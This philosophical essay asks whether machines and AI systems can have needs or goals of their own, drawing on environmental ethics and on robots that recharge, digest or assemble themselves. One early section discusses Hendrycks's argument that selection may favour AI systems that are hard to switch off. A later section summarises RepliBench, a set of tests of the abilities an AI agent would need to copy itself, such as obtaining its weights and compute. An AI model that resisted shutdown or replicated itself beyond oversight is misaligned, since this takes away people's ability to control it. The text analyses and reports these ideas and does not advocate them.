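Here z is a trait and w is the number of successors a system leaves. A bar means an average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance term measures whether systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures how far successors differ from the systems they came from.

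Suppose that half of all AI systems are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy (z = 0). The hard ones leave three successors each and the easy ones leave one. The average number of successors is 2 and its covariance with z is 0.5, so if the copies are exact, the share of hard systems rises by 0.5/2, from 50% to 75%. Suppose instead that developers notice the problem and remove the trait from a third of the hard systems' successors. The other term is then −0.25, and the share stays at 50%. AI developers can edit a system's successors, which a mouse can't do with its offspring, so the outcome depends heavily on whether developers notice the trait and want to remove it.

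Hendrycks thinks that competition will often keep them from doing so. In his example, a business is more likely to switch off an AI system that is simple to deactivate than one tied into its daily operations, so the second kind spreads. A system can also spread by looking useful when it isn't, because users can't always tell the difference. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he describes the move from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, to systems that learn for themselves and work in ways their makers don't fully understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems serve themselves.

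Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He says that an AI system that leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to systems that help people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to interpret. The definition is so broad that it also covers combine harvesters, which replaced farm workers and spread as farmers bought more of them. It is suitable for predicting what will spread, but not for determining whether a system has goals.

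The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have since objected in "The Selfish Machine?" that the evolution of AI looks more like domestication than selection in the wild. People choose which systems to copy, and they can choose docile ones, as breeders did with dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Hendrycks says that people could prevent the competition he describes, though it would take unprecedented coordination.

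If a feature that made an AI system hard to switch off spread in this way, then by Millikan's copying condition it would have the function of preventing shutdown. This goal would not need to come from any developer's intention. But mice and bacteria already depended on their own activity to stay alive when natural selection acted on them. A program that is switched off usually remains intact on a disk, so a feature could acquire the function of preventing shutdown without doing the program any good.

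## What is a need, and can a machine have one?

A program needs electricity to run, even though staying switched on may do it no good. A car likewise needs oil, because without it the engine's moving parts grind together, overheat and eventually seize. Andryushchenko can't have meant to deny this when she wrote that a machine has no needs.

"X needs Y in order to Z" means roughly that X can't Z without Y, and this is true of almost anything for a suitable Z. A fire, for example, needs oxygen in order to burn. A car needs engine oil in order to run, but running is a purpose people give it. If a museum buys the car to display it, the car no longer needs oil, because nobody wants it to run. But a dandelion still needs water even when a gardener wants it to die, and she may hope for a drought for that reason.

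She might also say that the dandelion needs weedkiller, where the Z is her own purpose, to kill the plant. A sceptic could claim that "needs water" works the same way. People usually want the plants they grow to live, so we leave "in order to stay alive" unspoken and mistake our own purpose for the plant's. An answer to the sceptic must find something other than a person's purpose that can supply the Z.

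### Flourishing, having a life and avoiding harm

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that to say a plant needs a certain environment is to say that it won't flourish without it. She was answering David Hume, who had doubted that anyone could infer what ought to be from what is. Anscombe thought the step from what a plant is like to what it needs was "not at all fishy". On her account, the plant has this need whatever anyone wants, though she conceded that the need will affect what you do only if you want the plant to flourish.

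This account covers the dandelion, but Anscombe didn't use it to separate plants from machines. Two pages earlier she had written that "machinery needs oil", because running without oil is bad for it, or it runs badly without oil. She offered these two explanations as if they were equivalent, and much of the later argument is about whether they are.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, thought that machines have no good of their own. He accepted that it is natural to call lubrication good for a car. But a good car is one that serves people's purposes well, so if keeping it in order serves anyone's good, it is the owner's or driver's. Only a being that can be well or ill, or can thrive, has a good of its own, and von Wright thought that these were the beings that have a life, including plants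 and animals. A driver who says that her car doesn't like the local roads is speaking metaphorically.

Von Wright's answer fits most people's intuitions, but it relies on how we use the word "life". People also talk about the life and the good of a family or a nation, and he doubted that such cases could be decided except by pointing to analogies in language. If people began to speak of robots as alive, he would have little basis for objecting. His account of illness doesn't help with plants either. He held that a person's heart or eyes are bad because of the pain they cause or the wants they frustrate, and a plant with diseased roots presumably has neither pains nor wants.

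David Wiggins, another British philosopher, kept the form "in order to Z" but fixed Z as avoiding harm. In "Claims of Need" (1985) he considered someone who needs £200 to buy a suit. Even if the suit costs £200, a friend can reply that he doesn't need the money because he doesn't need the suit. If he gives up the suit, he no longer needs the money. Wiggins thought "need" also had an absolute sense, in which a person needs something if, as things actually are, she can't avoid harm without it. Nobody can choose a different Z here, so a hunger striker still needs the food she refuses.

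Wiggins was writing about people and what a society owes them. McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, applied the idea to organisms generally. McLeod argued from the objectivity of needs and from how widely they occur among plants and animals, whereas Wiggins had relied on the verb "need" having two senses.

Either way, whether a machine can have needs depends on whether it can be harmed. Running an engine without oil damages it, but the damage is harm only if the engine had something to lose. Colton (2023) considers Wiggins's account inadequate and, in *To Have a Need*, ties needing to the quality of one's life. Roughly, you need something if your life will, or probably will, go worse without it. By that standard, a car would need oil only if it had a life that could go better or worse, so von Wright's problem returns.

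### Wants and original goals

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, tried to say what a car lacks. One of his examples was the Taj Mahal, which would decay if people neglected it. We ought to look after it, but for the sake of the people who value it and not for its own. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Something has a good of its own only if it has interests.
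2. Interests come from wants or strivings of some kind, such as wishes, urges, drives or natural tendencies to grow in a certain direction.
3. A mere thing, such as a building or a car, has none of these.
4. So a mere thing has no interests and no good of its own.

A plant growing towards the light seems to strive in this broad sense, yet Feinberg denied that plants have interests, because he thought that wanting something requires some awareness of it. In his view, a tree needs sunshine in the way that a car needs petrol. Without it the tree stops growing and the car stops moving, but neither event is a misfortune for the tree or the car. His argument therefore depends on awareness more than on striving, and it implies that a bacterium, like a car, has no interests.

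Paul Taylor, another American philosopher, distinguished the tree from the car. In *Respect for Nature* (1986) he described every organism, conscious or not, as "pursuing its own good in its own unique way". A tree can have a good without caring about it. Machines have goals too, but Taylor called these "derivative" and the goals of organisms "original", in passages that Moosavi quotes and defends in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Taylor seems to have become more confident about this, since a 1981 article of his had left open whether self-regulating machines could have a good of their own.

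Taylor's contrast is attractive, but "derivative" might mean that people made the machine, that they made it for their own use, or that its goals would not count as goals without people.

### From the flower to the wheelbarrow

Biologists can now build bacteria with synthetic genomes, and such a bacterium is both an organism and an artefact. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, says that this forces us to reconsider a "central dogma of environmental ethics", that organisms have goods of their own which deserve moral consideration and artefacts do not. Basl and Sandler (2013), in *The good of non-sentient entities*, argued that anyone who bases a plant's good on the history of selection behind its parts has to extend it to artefacts:

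1. Flowers make nectar because earlier flowers that made it attracted insects, which spread their pollen. Natural selection favoured nectar for that effect.
2. If a selection process favoured a thing's parts for their effects, the thing has goals.
3. If a thing has goals, it has a good of its own, and whatever helps it to reach those goals is good for it.
4. So a flower has a good of its own, although it feels nothing.
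5. A wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart because people selected that arrangement for its effect.
6. So the wheelbarrow also has goals, and a good of its own.

Anyone who says that a flower has needs and a wheelbarrow doesn't has to find a relevant difference between them. Basl and Sandler didn't think natural origin was one. They imagined a synthetic organism with only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. Taking away its food would be bad for it, no matter who designed its genome.

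They also didn't think it mattered that we have to mention people's intentions to explain a wheelbarrow's goals. To explain why poison ivy makes its toxin, we have to mention the animals that would otherwise eat it. And if parents could predispose their daughter to want to be a musician, she would still be the one who wanted it. Something made for someone's use can also have a good of its own. People bred some dogs to catch rats, but a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as for the owner. Alkaline soil is bad for blueberry bushes themselves, even when people bred them for their fruit.

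These examples show that an organism designed for a use can have a good of its own, but not that the use gives it one. The broken leg would be bad for the dog even if there were no rats left to catch, whereas it is hard to name anything that would be bad for a wheelbarrow if nobody had any use for it. Moosavi explains "derivative" along these lines. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. Without people's purposes, carrying passengers would be just another thing that cars can do. The car's goals are derivative because they depend on those purposes, not because people built it.

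Basl and Sandler find it plausible that even if humans died out, it would still be bad for a cast-iron pan to soak in water and for a car to rust. The pan is hard to judge fairly because we can hardly help thinking of it as something to cook with. A bomb is a better test. If a thing's goals determine what is good for it, then exploding is good for a bomb and lying in a field until it is harmless is bad for it, which seems wrong. A defender might compare the bomb to a salmon that dies after spawning, but injury and hunger were already bad for the salmon before it spawned, and nothing comparable is true of the bomb.

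### Two ways out, and a third

Basl and Sandler accept the conclusion that thermostats and wheelbarrows have goods of their own, but they don't think it follows that anyone must take these goods into account. Moosavi reports that other philosophers find the conclusion absurd and think it refutes the argument that the flower has a good of its own. If we follow them and deny that plants have a good, as Feinberg did, the puzzle disappears, but then pouring acid on a fungus isn't literally bad for the fungus.

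A third option is to accept that a plant has a good of its own but to base that good on something other than natural selection. Selection is a doubtful basis anyway, because the philosopher Mark Bedau argued that populations of clay crystals can meet the conditions for it, and nobody thinks that a clay crystal benefits when its kind spreads. Self-maintenance looks more promising because it distinguishes a plant, whose leaves and roots help to build and feed one another, from a wheelbarrow, which does nothing to keep itself in existence.

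In considering a reply of this sort, Basl and Sandler pointed out that computers also respond to disturbances and protect themselves, for instance when a fan speeds up to cool a hot processor or software removes a virus. But fans and processors don't make each other, so this is regulation without self-maintenance. Basl and Sandler had a better objection to appeals to metabolism. If metabolism is simply part of being alive, appealing to it only repeats that living things have a good of their own and other things don't, without explaining why.

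Moosavi also doubts that self-maintenance alone makes survival good for a system, and reports Garson's counterexample of panic disorder. One attack makes a person watch anxiously for the next and avoid the places where she might learn that her fears are false. These habits help sustain the disorder in different ways, yet nobody would say that the disorder needs her to stay at home. A defender can reasonably answer that a disorder is a pattern within a person, not a separate system with its own supply of energy, but this doesn't explain why ceasing to exist would be bad for a system that does have one.

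Moosavi's own solution is to give up deriving a good from facts about causes. When we say that the heart is for pumping blood, she argues, we already assume that someone benefits from the pumping. A car's functions benefit a person. A wild plant's roots have a function even if no outsider benefits, so the beneficiary must be the plant. This argument supports Taylor's distinction between organisms and machines, but only for someone who already agrees that functions require a beneficiary and that roots have functions of this kind. Feinberg would not have agreed, because he thought people assign plants their functions.

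### Five cases

The table applies each account to five cases. "Yes" means the thing has needs or a good of its own. The robot drives to a charger when its battery runs low but can't make or repair its own parts, and the language-model agent does tasks such as booking flights. Most of these philosophers didn't discuss such machines, so the entries for the machines are inferences from their accounts.

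| Account | Car | Robot that recharges itself | Bacterium | Human | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe: it does badly without what it needs | Only as "machinery needs oil" | As for the car | Yes | Yes | As for the car |
| Von Wright: it has a life | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wiggins: it comes to harm without what it needs | No, only to damage | No, only to damage | Probably, if we extend his account as McLeod does | Yes | Only if something can harm it |
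| Feinberg: it has wants | No | No | No | Yes | Only if it has awareness and wants |
| Taylor: its goals are original | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Basl and Sandler: selection favoured its parts for their effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-maintenance: its activity rebuilds its parts | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Unlike the car, the robot looks for electricity when its battery runs low, but it needs the charge only to keep moving and do a job for its owner. If the owner no longer wants the job done, the robot doesn't need a charge, just as the museum car doesn't need oil.

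On Basl and Sandler's account, what is good for the language-model agent depends on what its developers selected it to do. If they selected it to complete users' tasks, losing its internet connection halfway through booking a flight would be bad for it. Shutting it down after the booking would not be bad for it, unless the developers had also selected it to keep running.

### Do needs without feeling create moral claims?

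Even if a bacterium has needs of its own, it doesn't follow that anyone owes it anything. Human needs don't always create claims either. A burglar may need a way past a lock, but nobody owes him one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, people can claim to have many kinds of needs, and philosophers have given several accounts of which ones matter morally. Anscombe thought nobody could infer from facts about needs what we "morally ought" to do, though she also thought that phrase had lost its meaning outside a belief in divine law.

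Biocentrists such as Taylor hold that every living thing matters morally, because having a good of its own is enough for it to deserve consideration. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that feeling is probably an adaptation that helps animals avoid threats to their lives. If feeling serves this more basic end, it would be odd to care about the pain but not about the life it protects. Kallhoff (2022), in *Plants in Ethics*, argues that a plant's capacity to flourish gives us a reason to respect it morally, and that "flourishing" both describes and evaluates how the plant is doing.

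Feinberg and the animal ethicist Peter Singer required feeling or awareness. Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations* allows that there may be good reasons to handle a rock carefully, but holds that the rock can't claim good treatment from us. He thought the same of trees. A reply to Goodpaster is that the origin of a capacity doesn't determine its importance. Pain may have evolved because it keeps animals alive, but it matters to the animal that feels it even when it doesn't help the animal survive.

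Basl has since argued, in a 2019 book, that plants and machines both have interests but that these generally carry no moral weight. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to shut down or destroy the machines around her before she dies, and he thinks she would do nothing wrong if she did. Moosavi agrees, but points out that this would also be true if machines had no interests, so the example can't show that they have interests without moral weight.

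*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, bases its case for moral concern about AI systems on a realistic possibility that some will soon be conscious or will be agents in a demanding sense. Such a case doesn't have to depend on needs, and a system could need electricity without being conscious or an agent in that sense.

Boiling a kettle kills bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks this needs justifying. A biocentrist can say that the bacteria have a moral claim, but that a person's wish for tea outweighs it. If every human convenience outweighs the claim, though, it is hard to see what difference the claim makes. A robot that rebuilt its own parts but felt nothing would need metal and energy much as a bacterium needs sugar, so by the biocentrist's reasoning it would be arbitrary to deny the robot a claim just because it isn't alive.

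## How far can machines charge, feed and repair themselves?

Some robots can steer towards a charger, run on digested flies, or drop a failed part and pick up a working one, but nobody has yet built a robot that rebuilds its own parts from metal and energy the way a bacterium rebuilds itself from sugar. People did some of the work in all of these existing cases. It is easy to miss how much, because roboticists borrow words such as "feeding" and "growth" from biology.

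### Three meanings of "metabolism"

The British philosopher Margaret Boden wanted to know whether anything in a computer or a robotics laboratory could count as alive. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, separated three things that people may mean by "metabolism":

- *Energy dependence*: the thing needs energy in order to exist and to go on existing.
- *An energy store*: the individual has a limited supply of its own, which it collects or someone gives it, and it spends this supply on what it does.
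- *Bodily upkeep*: the individual also uses energy and matter to build, grow and maintain its own body.

Energy dependence is an easy condition to meet. The biologist Tom Ray wrote computer programs that copied themselves, competed for memory and evolved, and he regarded them as a form of life. They depend on energy, since they vanish when the computer is unplugged. But as Boden points out, an active volcano wouldn't exist without huge amounts of energy either.

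A simulated store of energy differs from a real one. In the computer game *Creatures* (1996), players raise small animals called norns, whose bodies have 255 kinds of virtual chemical and a rough model of how an animal uses glucose. Boden argued that norns have no actual metabolism because there is no actual glucose. A norn can starve while the computer running it has enough electricity, because the norn's hunger is a number in memory.

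Biologists usually use "self-maintenance" to mean bodily upkeep. Boden argues that an organism that took in energy only at the moment of using it would die in the first shortage, so organisms store some. They then need to convert food into the store, convert the store into a form that every process in the body can use, and clear away the waste. She concludes that upkeep requires a network of biochemical processes, though not necessarily carbon-based ones. Her argument shows that upkeep takes several coordinated processes, but it is less convincing on whether they must be biochemical. A machine might in principle store energy in batteries, distribute it through wires and discard its worn parts. It therefore seems fairer to ask whether each robot maintains its body, by whatever means.

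### The tortoises' hutch

Grey Walter's first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, were among the earliest robots with a way to recharge themselves. Walter built them at home in Bristol with his wife Vivian and showed them to the press in 1949. His published accounts left out much of how they worked. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* reconstructs the missing details from unpublished notes, a circuit diagram and photographs.

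A tortoise had one photocell, two valves, two relays and two motors. In the dark it looped slowly across the floor while its photocell rotated. When the photocell detected a moderate light, the steering stopped and the drive motor went to full speed, which sent the tortoise roughly towards the light. If the light was very bright, the steering started again and the tortoise veered away.

Walter's recharging scheme relied on how this circuit behaved as the battery ran down. The valves amplified the photocell's signal less, so a lamp that repelled a fully charged tortoise would attract one with a weak battery. He put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in a hutch. A tortoise with a weak battery would drive in, and the charger would hold it still until the battery was full. Then the lamp would repel it and it would leave. The tortoise needed no battery gauge, because losing charge changed how it steered.

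However, Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked properly. Long-exposure photographs, with a candle on Elsie's back to trace the path, show the tortoise getting into the hutch. The BBC also filmed this, with commentary saying that Elsie ran home to charge when its batteries began to fail. But Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot to give a straight path. Walter himself wrote that, if left alone, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside", having used up their energy searching for light or pushing at obstacles. The lamp later set the hutch on fire. The replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger, and stops on its floor switched the tortoise off as it came in.

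The charger apparently served only the six-volt battery, so even if the recharging cycle had worked perfectly, someone would still have had to replace the 45-volt hearing-aid battery that the valves also needed. The tortoises could find their way to a charger, but nobody has shown that they could keep themselves running, as Teplov's imagined tortoises did on sunlight.

Boden believed that the tortoises stopped what they were doing to recharge, and she said that robots like them could count as alive if an energy store were enough for life. Holland's evidence casts doubt on her example but hardly affects her point, because under her definition someone else can fill the store. The tortoise that Kopytov and colleagues designed could not recharge at all, but it would still qualify until its batteries ran out. An energy store is therefore a weak sign that a machine has needs of its own.

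### Working for a charge

In the 1990s the computer scientist Luc Steels and the animal behaviourist David McFarland devised a small world in which robots had to work for their electricity. A laboratory at the Free University of Brussels built it, with robots made largely of Lego. In the magazine Cabinet, Steels compared the robots with Walter's tortoises and said his group had added "competitors and the need to do work".

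Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* describes robots that found their charging station by steering towards the bright white light above it. Boxes with lamps inside competed with the robots for energy by drawing on the same supply as the station. Steels called the lamps parasites in a 1995 text for the arts festival Ars Electronica. When a robot knocked against a box, the lamp inside dimmed, which left more energy for the station.

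The robots fought the boxes without being programmed to. One routine steered them towards the lamps, and another made them back off whenever they touched something. Together these made a robot drive into a box, retreat and drive into it again until the lamp dimmed and no longer attracted it. A stronger lamp took more knocks, but the number of knocks was not written into the program. A later version added a "head", a camera that could see well but could not move, so it needed the mobile robots' cooperation to reach the charging station.

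The scarcity was real in a way that a norn's hunger is not, because current that went to the lamps did not reach the station. But the researchers had created it by connecting the boxes to the supply, and they had also built the robots and their world. The robots used the energy they gained only for more driving and knocking, and none of it went into repairing a robot.

A robot that has to work and refuel must decide when to switch between the two. In 1997, McFarland and Emmet Spier studied this as a problem in which a system must keep two resources from running too low. They showed that a simple rule can solve it. The robot multiplies its shortage of each resource by how strongly it senses that the resource is available, then pursues the resource with the higher score.

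Suppose a robot is 40 units short of fuel and 30 units behind with its work. It senses the distant charger at a strength of 0.5 and the nearby work at 0.9. Multiplying each shortfall by its signal strength gives fuel a score of 20 and work a score of 27, so the robot works. An hour later it may be 60 units short of fuel and only 10 behind with its work. If the signals are unchanged, fuel now scores 30 and work 9, so it leaves to recharge. The rule uses only the current shortfalls and signals and leaves out the energy needed for travel. If the charger and the work are far apart, a robot can waste much of its charge going back and forth.

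An animal must find both food and water to stay alive. The robot's two resources, work and fuel, are less alike, because its owner wants the work and the fuel lets the robot do more of it.

### Robots that digest

Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish, John Greenman and colleagues in Bristol built robots called EcoBots that ran on food instead of recharging at a station. EcoBots use microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food without oxygen and pass electrons to an electrode. The electrons can power a circuit as they flow through it to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen.

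EcoBot-II, which the group described in 2005, had eight of these cells. The researchers stocked them with bacteria from sewage sludge and added dead flies as fuel. The cells produced far too little power to run a motor continuously, so the robot stood still while it stored charge, then moved a short way towards a light, sent a temperature reading by radio, and stopped to recharge.

The researchers had to put the flies into EcoBot-II by hand. EcoBot-III, from 2010, collected its own food and water, but people still stocked the places where it fed. It passed the food through an artificial gut to 48 small fuel cells and expelled the waste. Its builders wanted it to do this for seven days, and they reported that it could sustain itself, though it worked very slowly.

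An EcoBot contains metabolism in Boden's full sense, since the bacteria in its fuel cells grow, divide and replace themselves. This renews the living layer on the electrode that produces the power. The robot and the bacteria depend on each other, because the robot brings the food and the bacteria supply the electricity that moves it. But the bacteria don't make wheels, pumps or wires, so a person has to replace those when they wear out. A cow also relies on microbes in its gut, but it uses what they release to grow and repair its own body.

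### Growing from spare parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) noted in *Robot Metabolism* that a typical robot can learn new behaviour but can't grow or repair its body. They proposed two rules for a process to count as robot metabolism. The robot must grow on its own or with help only from robots made of the same components. Its surroundings may supply only energy and material, and the material must come in the form of robots or robot parts.

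Their building block is the Truss Link, a bar 28 centimetres long that can stretch to 43. It has a magnetic connector at each end and carries its own batteries. One link on its own can only crawl forwards and backwards. In their main experiment, links joined up in stages:

1. Six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle joined the star to make a flat diamond with a tail.
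3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a ten-degree slope.

Wyder and colleagues also had a robot replace a link. The tetrahedron took hold of a fresh link, and its old walking stick then withdrew its magnets, fell off and rolled away down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled twice to get into position, picked up the new link and walked on. Links let go automatically when their batteries run low, which the researchers compare to the programmed death of cells in an animal. The comparison is loose, because a link with a flat battery would work again after a recharge.

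A human operator controlled the links in every physical experiment, either with keyboard commands or by starting a prepared sequence of movements. People also built the slope, ledge and obstacle to suit the robot. Folding into a tetrahedron took 37 attempts. During these, the researchers moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned to steer. The fold succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. The researchers also let robots fall off a ledge to see whether they could put themselves back together. Some did, but several attempts failed, and some links flew off down the ramp.

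To find out how much the operator contributed, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat diamond formed in 44.3% of the runs and the tetrahedron in none. The researchers argued that more runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron, so links could "grow" even by acting at random. The operator's success shows that a tetrahedron is possible, but the chance under random commands could still be far too small for one to form in practice.

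Other robots have done something similar without anyone steering them. CORDIS's *Introducing a new robotic class with abilities outperforming existing machines* describes a European project whose robots merged into larger bodies, each under a single controller. They could remove or replace a faulty part, even the "brain unit" that controlled the rest. The need for a person to steer by keyboard is therefore probably temporary. A bigger problem is that all these robots use parts that somebody else made.

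Boden thought that a peg leg or a cochlear implant isn't strictly alive, even if it works very well and feels like part of the person, because the person's metabolism neither built it nor maintains it. A Truss Link robot consists entirely of parts like this. It can fit a spare link, but it can't make one or mend a broken motor, and each link costs its human makers more than $200 in materials.

Wyder and colleagues would probably answer that animals use ready-made parts too, since they compare their links to the 20 or so amino acids from which living things build proteins. That is fair, because people can't make nine of those amino acids and have to eat them. But an amino acid does almost nothing by itself, and a cell needs ribosomes, which it has made itself, to join amino acids into a working protein. A Truss Link is already a complete small robot before the larger one picks it up. The larger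 robot does the last step of its own construction and people do the rest, though this is still more than Walter's or Steels's robots did.

### When hunger is a number

The robots described so far had builders who decided in advance what would make them seek energy. A robot can also learn to maintain its supplies if its designers reward it for doing so. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to calculate such a reward, in a theory they call homeostatic reinforcement learning. They wanted to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies in balance, but the same calculation works in a program.

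The theory starts from a *set point*, the value at which some internal quantity ought to stay. *Drive* measures how far the quantity is from its set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If there are several quantities, such as blood sugar and body temperature, their distances from their set points all add to the drive. In the simplest version there is one quantity, and the drive is the square of its distance from the set point. If the set point for blood sugar is 100, the rewards come out like this:

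| Blood sugar before | Blood sugar after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Ten units of food are worth seven times as much to a very hungry animal as to a slightly hungry one, and an animal that has had enough is worse off if it eats more. This fits animal behavior much better than a fixed reward for each mouthful would.

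There seems to be a loophole, because an animal could starve itself in order to enjoy a larger reward later. But starving has a cost as well. If blood sugar falls from 100 to 60, the reward is −1,600, and climbing back earns exactly 1,600. The animal gains nothing, and it loses if later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the recovery is worth only 1,440, so the animal is 160 worse off. In general, with drives D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, and a discount γ between 0 and 1, the total reward is

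D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives low, which means staying close to the set point. Keramati and Gutkin used this result to argue that collecting reward and keeping the body stable are the same task.

Suppose a robot learns in this way to regulate its battery charge, and its designer sets the target at 100. If the designer had set it at 60 instead, the robot would learn to hold its charge at 60, and charging from 60 to 70 would earn a reward of −100. Nothing in the calculation shows that either target is better for the robot.

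An animal's set point can also move. During a fever, the brain regulates body temperature around a higher value than usual, but the temperature that would kill the animal stays roughly the same. The set point is therefore different from the limits on Ashby's essential variables, and the formula for drive contains only the set point. An animal's set point usually lies within those limits, because animals that regulated themselves around a deadly value left no descendants. In a program, a designer has to make sure of this, and in a simulation someone usually chose the limits too.

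A real robot is somewhere in between. It stops when its battery runs out, whatever set point someone chose, so a sensible set point for the battery isn't arbitrary. But as with Teplov's tortoise, the charge only keeps the robot moving and doesn't hold its body together.

Some roboticists openly say that a robot's needs belong to its designer. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) addresses robots that explore out of programmed curiosity and so learn many things their users have no use for. Its Purpose Framework separates *purposes*, which are what people want from a robot, from *desires*, which represent those purposes inside the robot. A desire that the robot learns from its user is a "mission", and one that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery sufficiently charged, is a "need". The paper says that a need can generally be seen as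 a purpose of the designer's.

They class a robot's homeostatic needs, such as its battery level and the condition of its wheels and gripper, as extrinsic, and its needs for new knowledge and skills as intrinsic. They use the two words as psychologists do. A rat's hunger is also extrinsic in this sense, because the rat eats to get energy, yet hunger seems to belong to an animal at least as much as curiosity does. The label therefore doesn't settle whether the robot's needs are its own. Their remark about the designer's purposes is more relevant to that question, but it concerns only where a need came from, and a need that came from a designer could still serve the robot.

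An example from Baldassarre and colleagues suggests that a robot's energy need doesn't serve the robot. They imagine a robot whose energy need has a value only while it is touching its charger. The emptier the battery, the higher the value, so contact with the charger is worth 0.7 at 30% charge. Away from the charger, the value is zero whether the battery is full or nearly flat, so it can't measure how well the robot is doing. It is still a sensible way to send a robot to its charger at the right time, and Baldassarre and colleagues offer it only as a simple illustration.

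### Making robots vulnerable

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers build robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could be harmed and could detect the harm as it happened. Engineers normally try to make robots tough. Man and Damasio thought that a machine that had to keep such a vulnerable body within safe limits would have a basis for judging what was good or bad for it, and might develop an equivalent of feeling.

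Their proposal avoids the problem of an arbitrary set point, because a body that can tear has limits set by its material rather than by a number in a program. But vulnerability isn't enough to give a machine needs, since a snowman is vulnerable too. The robot would also have to act to prevent or repair damage.

Man and Damasio have since tried part of the idea in software. In 2022, they and Hartmut Neven described a neural network that sorted pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. The network's decisions affected what it took in, and this could raise or lower its learning rate, which is how much it changes in response to each new example. A run of bad decisions could therefore damage its ability to learn. This vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one when the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, and its advantage was greatest when the changes came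 fastest.

The regulated quantity in this network affects how well the network itself works, whereas a norn's hunger matters only because the game's rules give it consequences. But the researchers wrote the rule connecting the pictures to the learning rate, and they could undo any damage by loading an earlier copy.

Also in 2022, Hedan Bai, Robert Shepherd and colleagues at Cornell University described a soft four-legged robot with light-carrying sensors in a self-healing rubber. After someone cut one of its legs, the robot detected the damage and the cut closed. This comes closer to mending a part than the Truss Links do, since they swap parts instead. But the rubber heals because of its chemistry, and would presumably heal just as well with the robot switched off. An animal's wound closes only while the animal is alive, because the animal has to spend energy making new skin.

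### Programs that copy themselves

A program can get by without repairing anything if it can make a fresh copy of itself on another computer. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests don't ask an AI agent to escape. They measure separately the abilities that an agent would need in order to spread without human help:

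- getting money and computing power;
- getting hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- setting up a working copy on another computer;
- keeping that copy running for a long time.

The best models of early 2025 passed many of the tasks, including renting computers from cloud companies when they already had the means to pay. They did worse at passing companies' identity checks and at setting up copies that would keep running for long. The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving quickly. Later in 2025 it reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen steeply over two years. Newer models are more capable still, so the early failures are a poor guide to what an agent could do now. The tests also took place under controlled conditions, and passing them doesn't show that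 a model would try to copy itself without being asked.

An agent that passed every test would still not maintain itself in Boden's full sense. The fans, disks and power supplies in a data centre wear out, and the agent makes none of them. Even if it earned enough to pay its own bills, it would be paying a company whose technicians replace the failed disks.

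## Could a computer program have goals of its own?

A program depends on people to replace its worn-out disks, whereas a bacterium makes its own parts. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, thinks that this difference keeps programs, language models included, from having goals of their own. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system can set its own goals only if it manufactures itself, as a cell does.
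2. An algorithm, meaning a sequence of exactly defined steps, doesn't manufacture itself. People supply its instructions, its data, its objective and the computer it runs on.
3. So an algorithm's goals always come from outside, and it always acts on behalf of someone else.

Jaeger thinks making a language model larger would bring it no closer to having its own goals, because size wouldn't give it the kind of organisation it lacks.

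Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, is more concerned with who benefits:

1. A system has purposes of its own only if its activity serves to keep the system itself going.
2. A machine's activity serves its maker or user. A thermostat exists whether it is on or off, so it doesn't work in order to exist.
3. So a machine's purposes are not its own.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner work, which is good for the owner.

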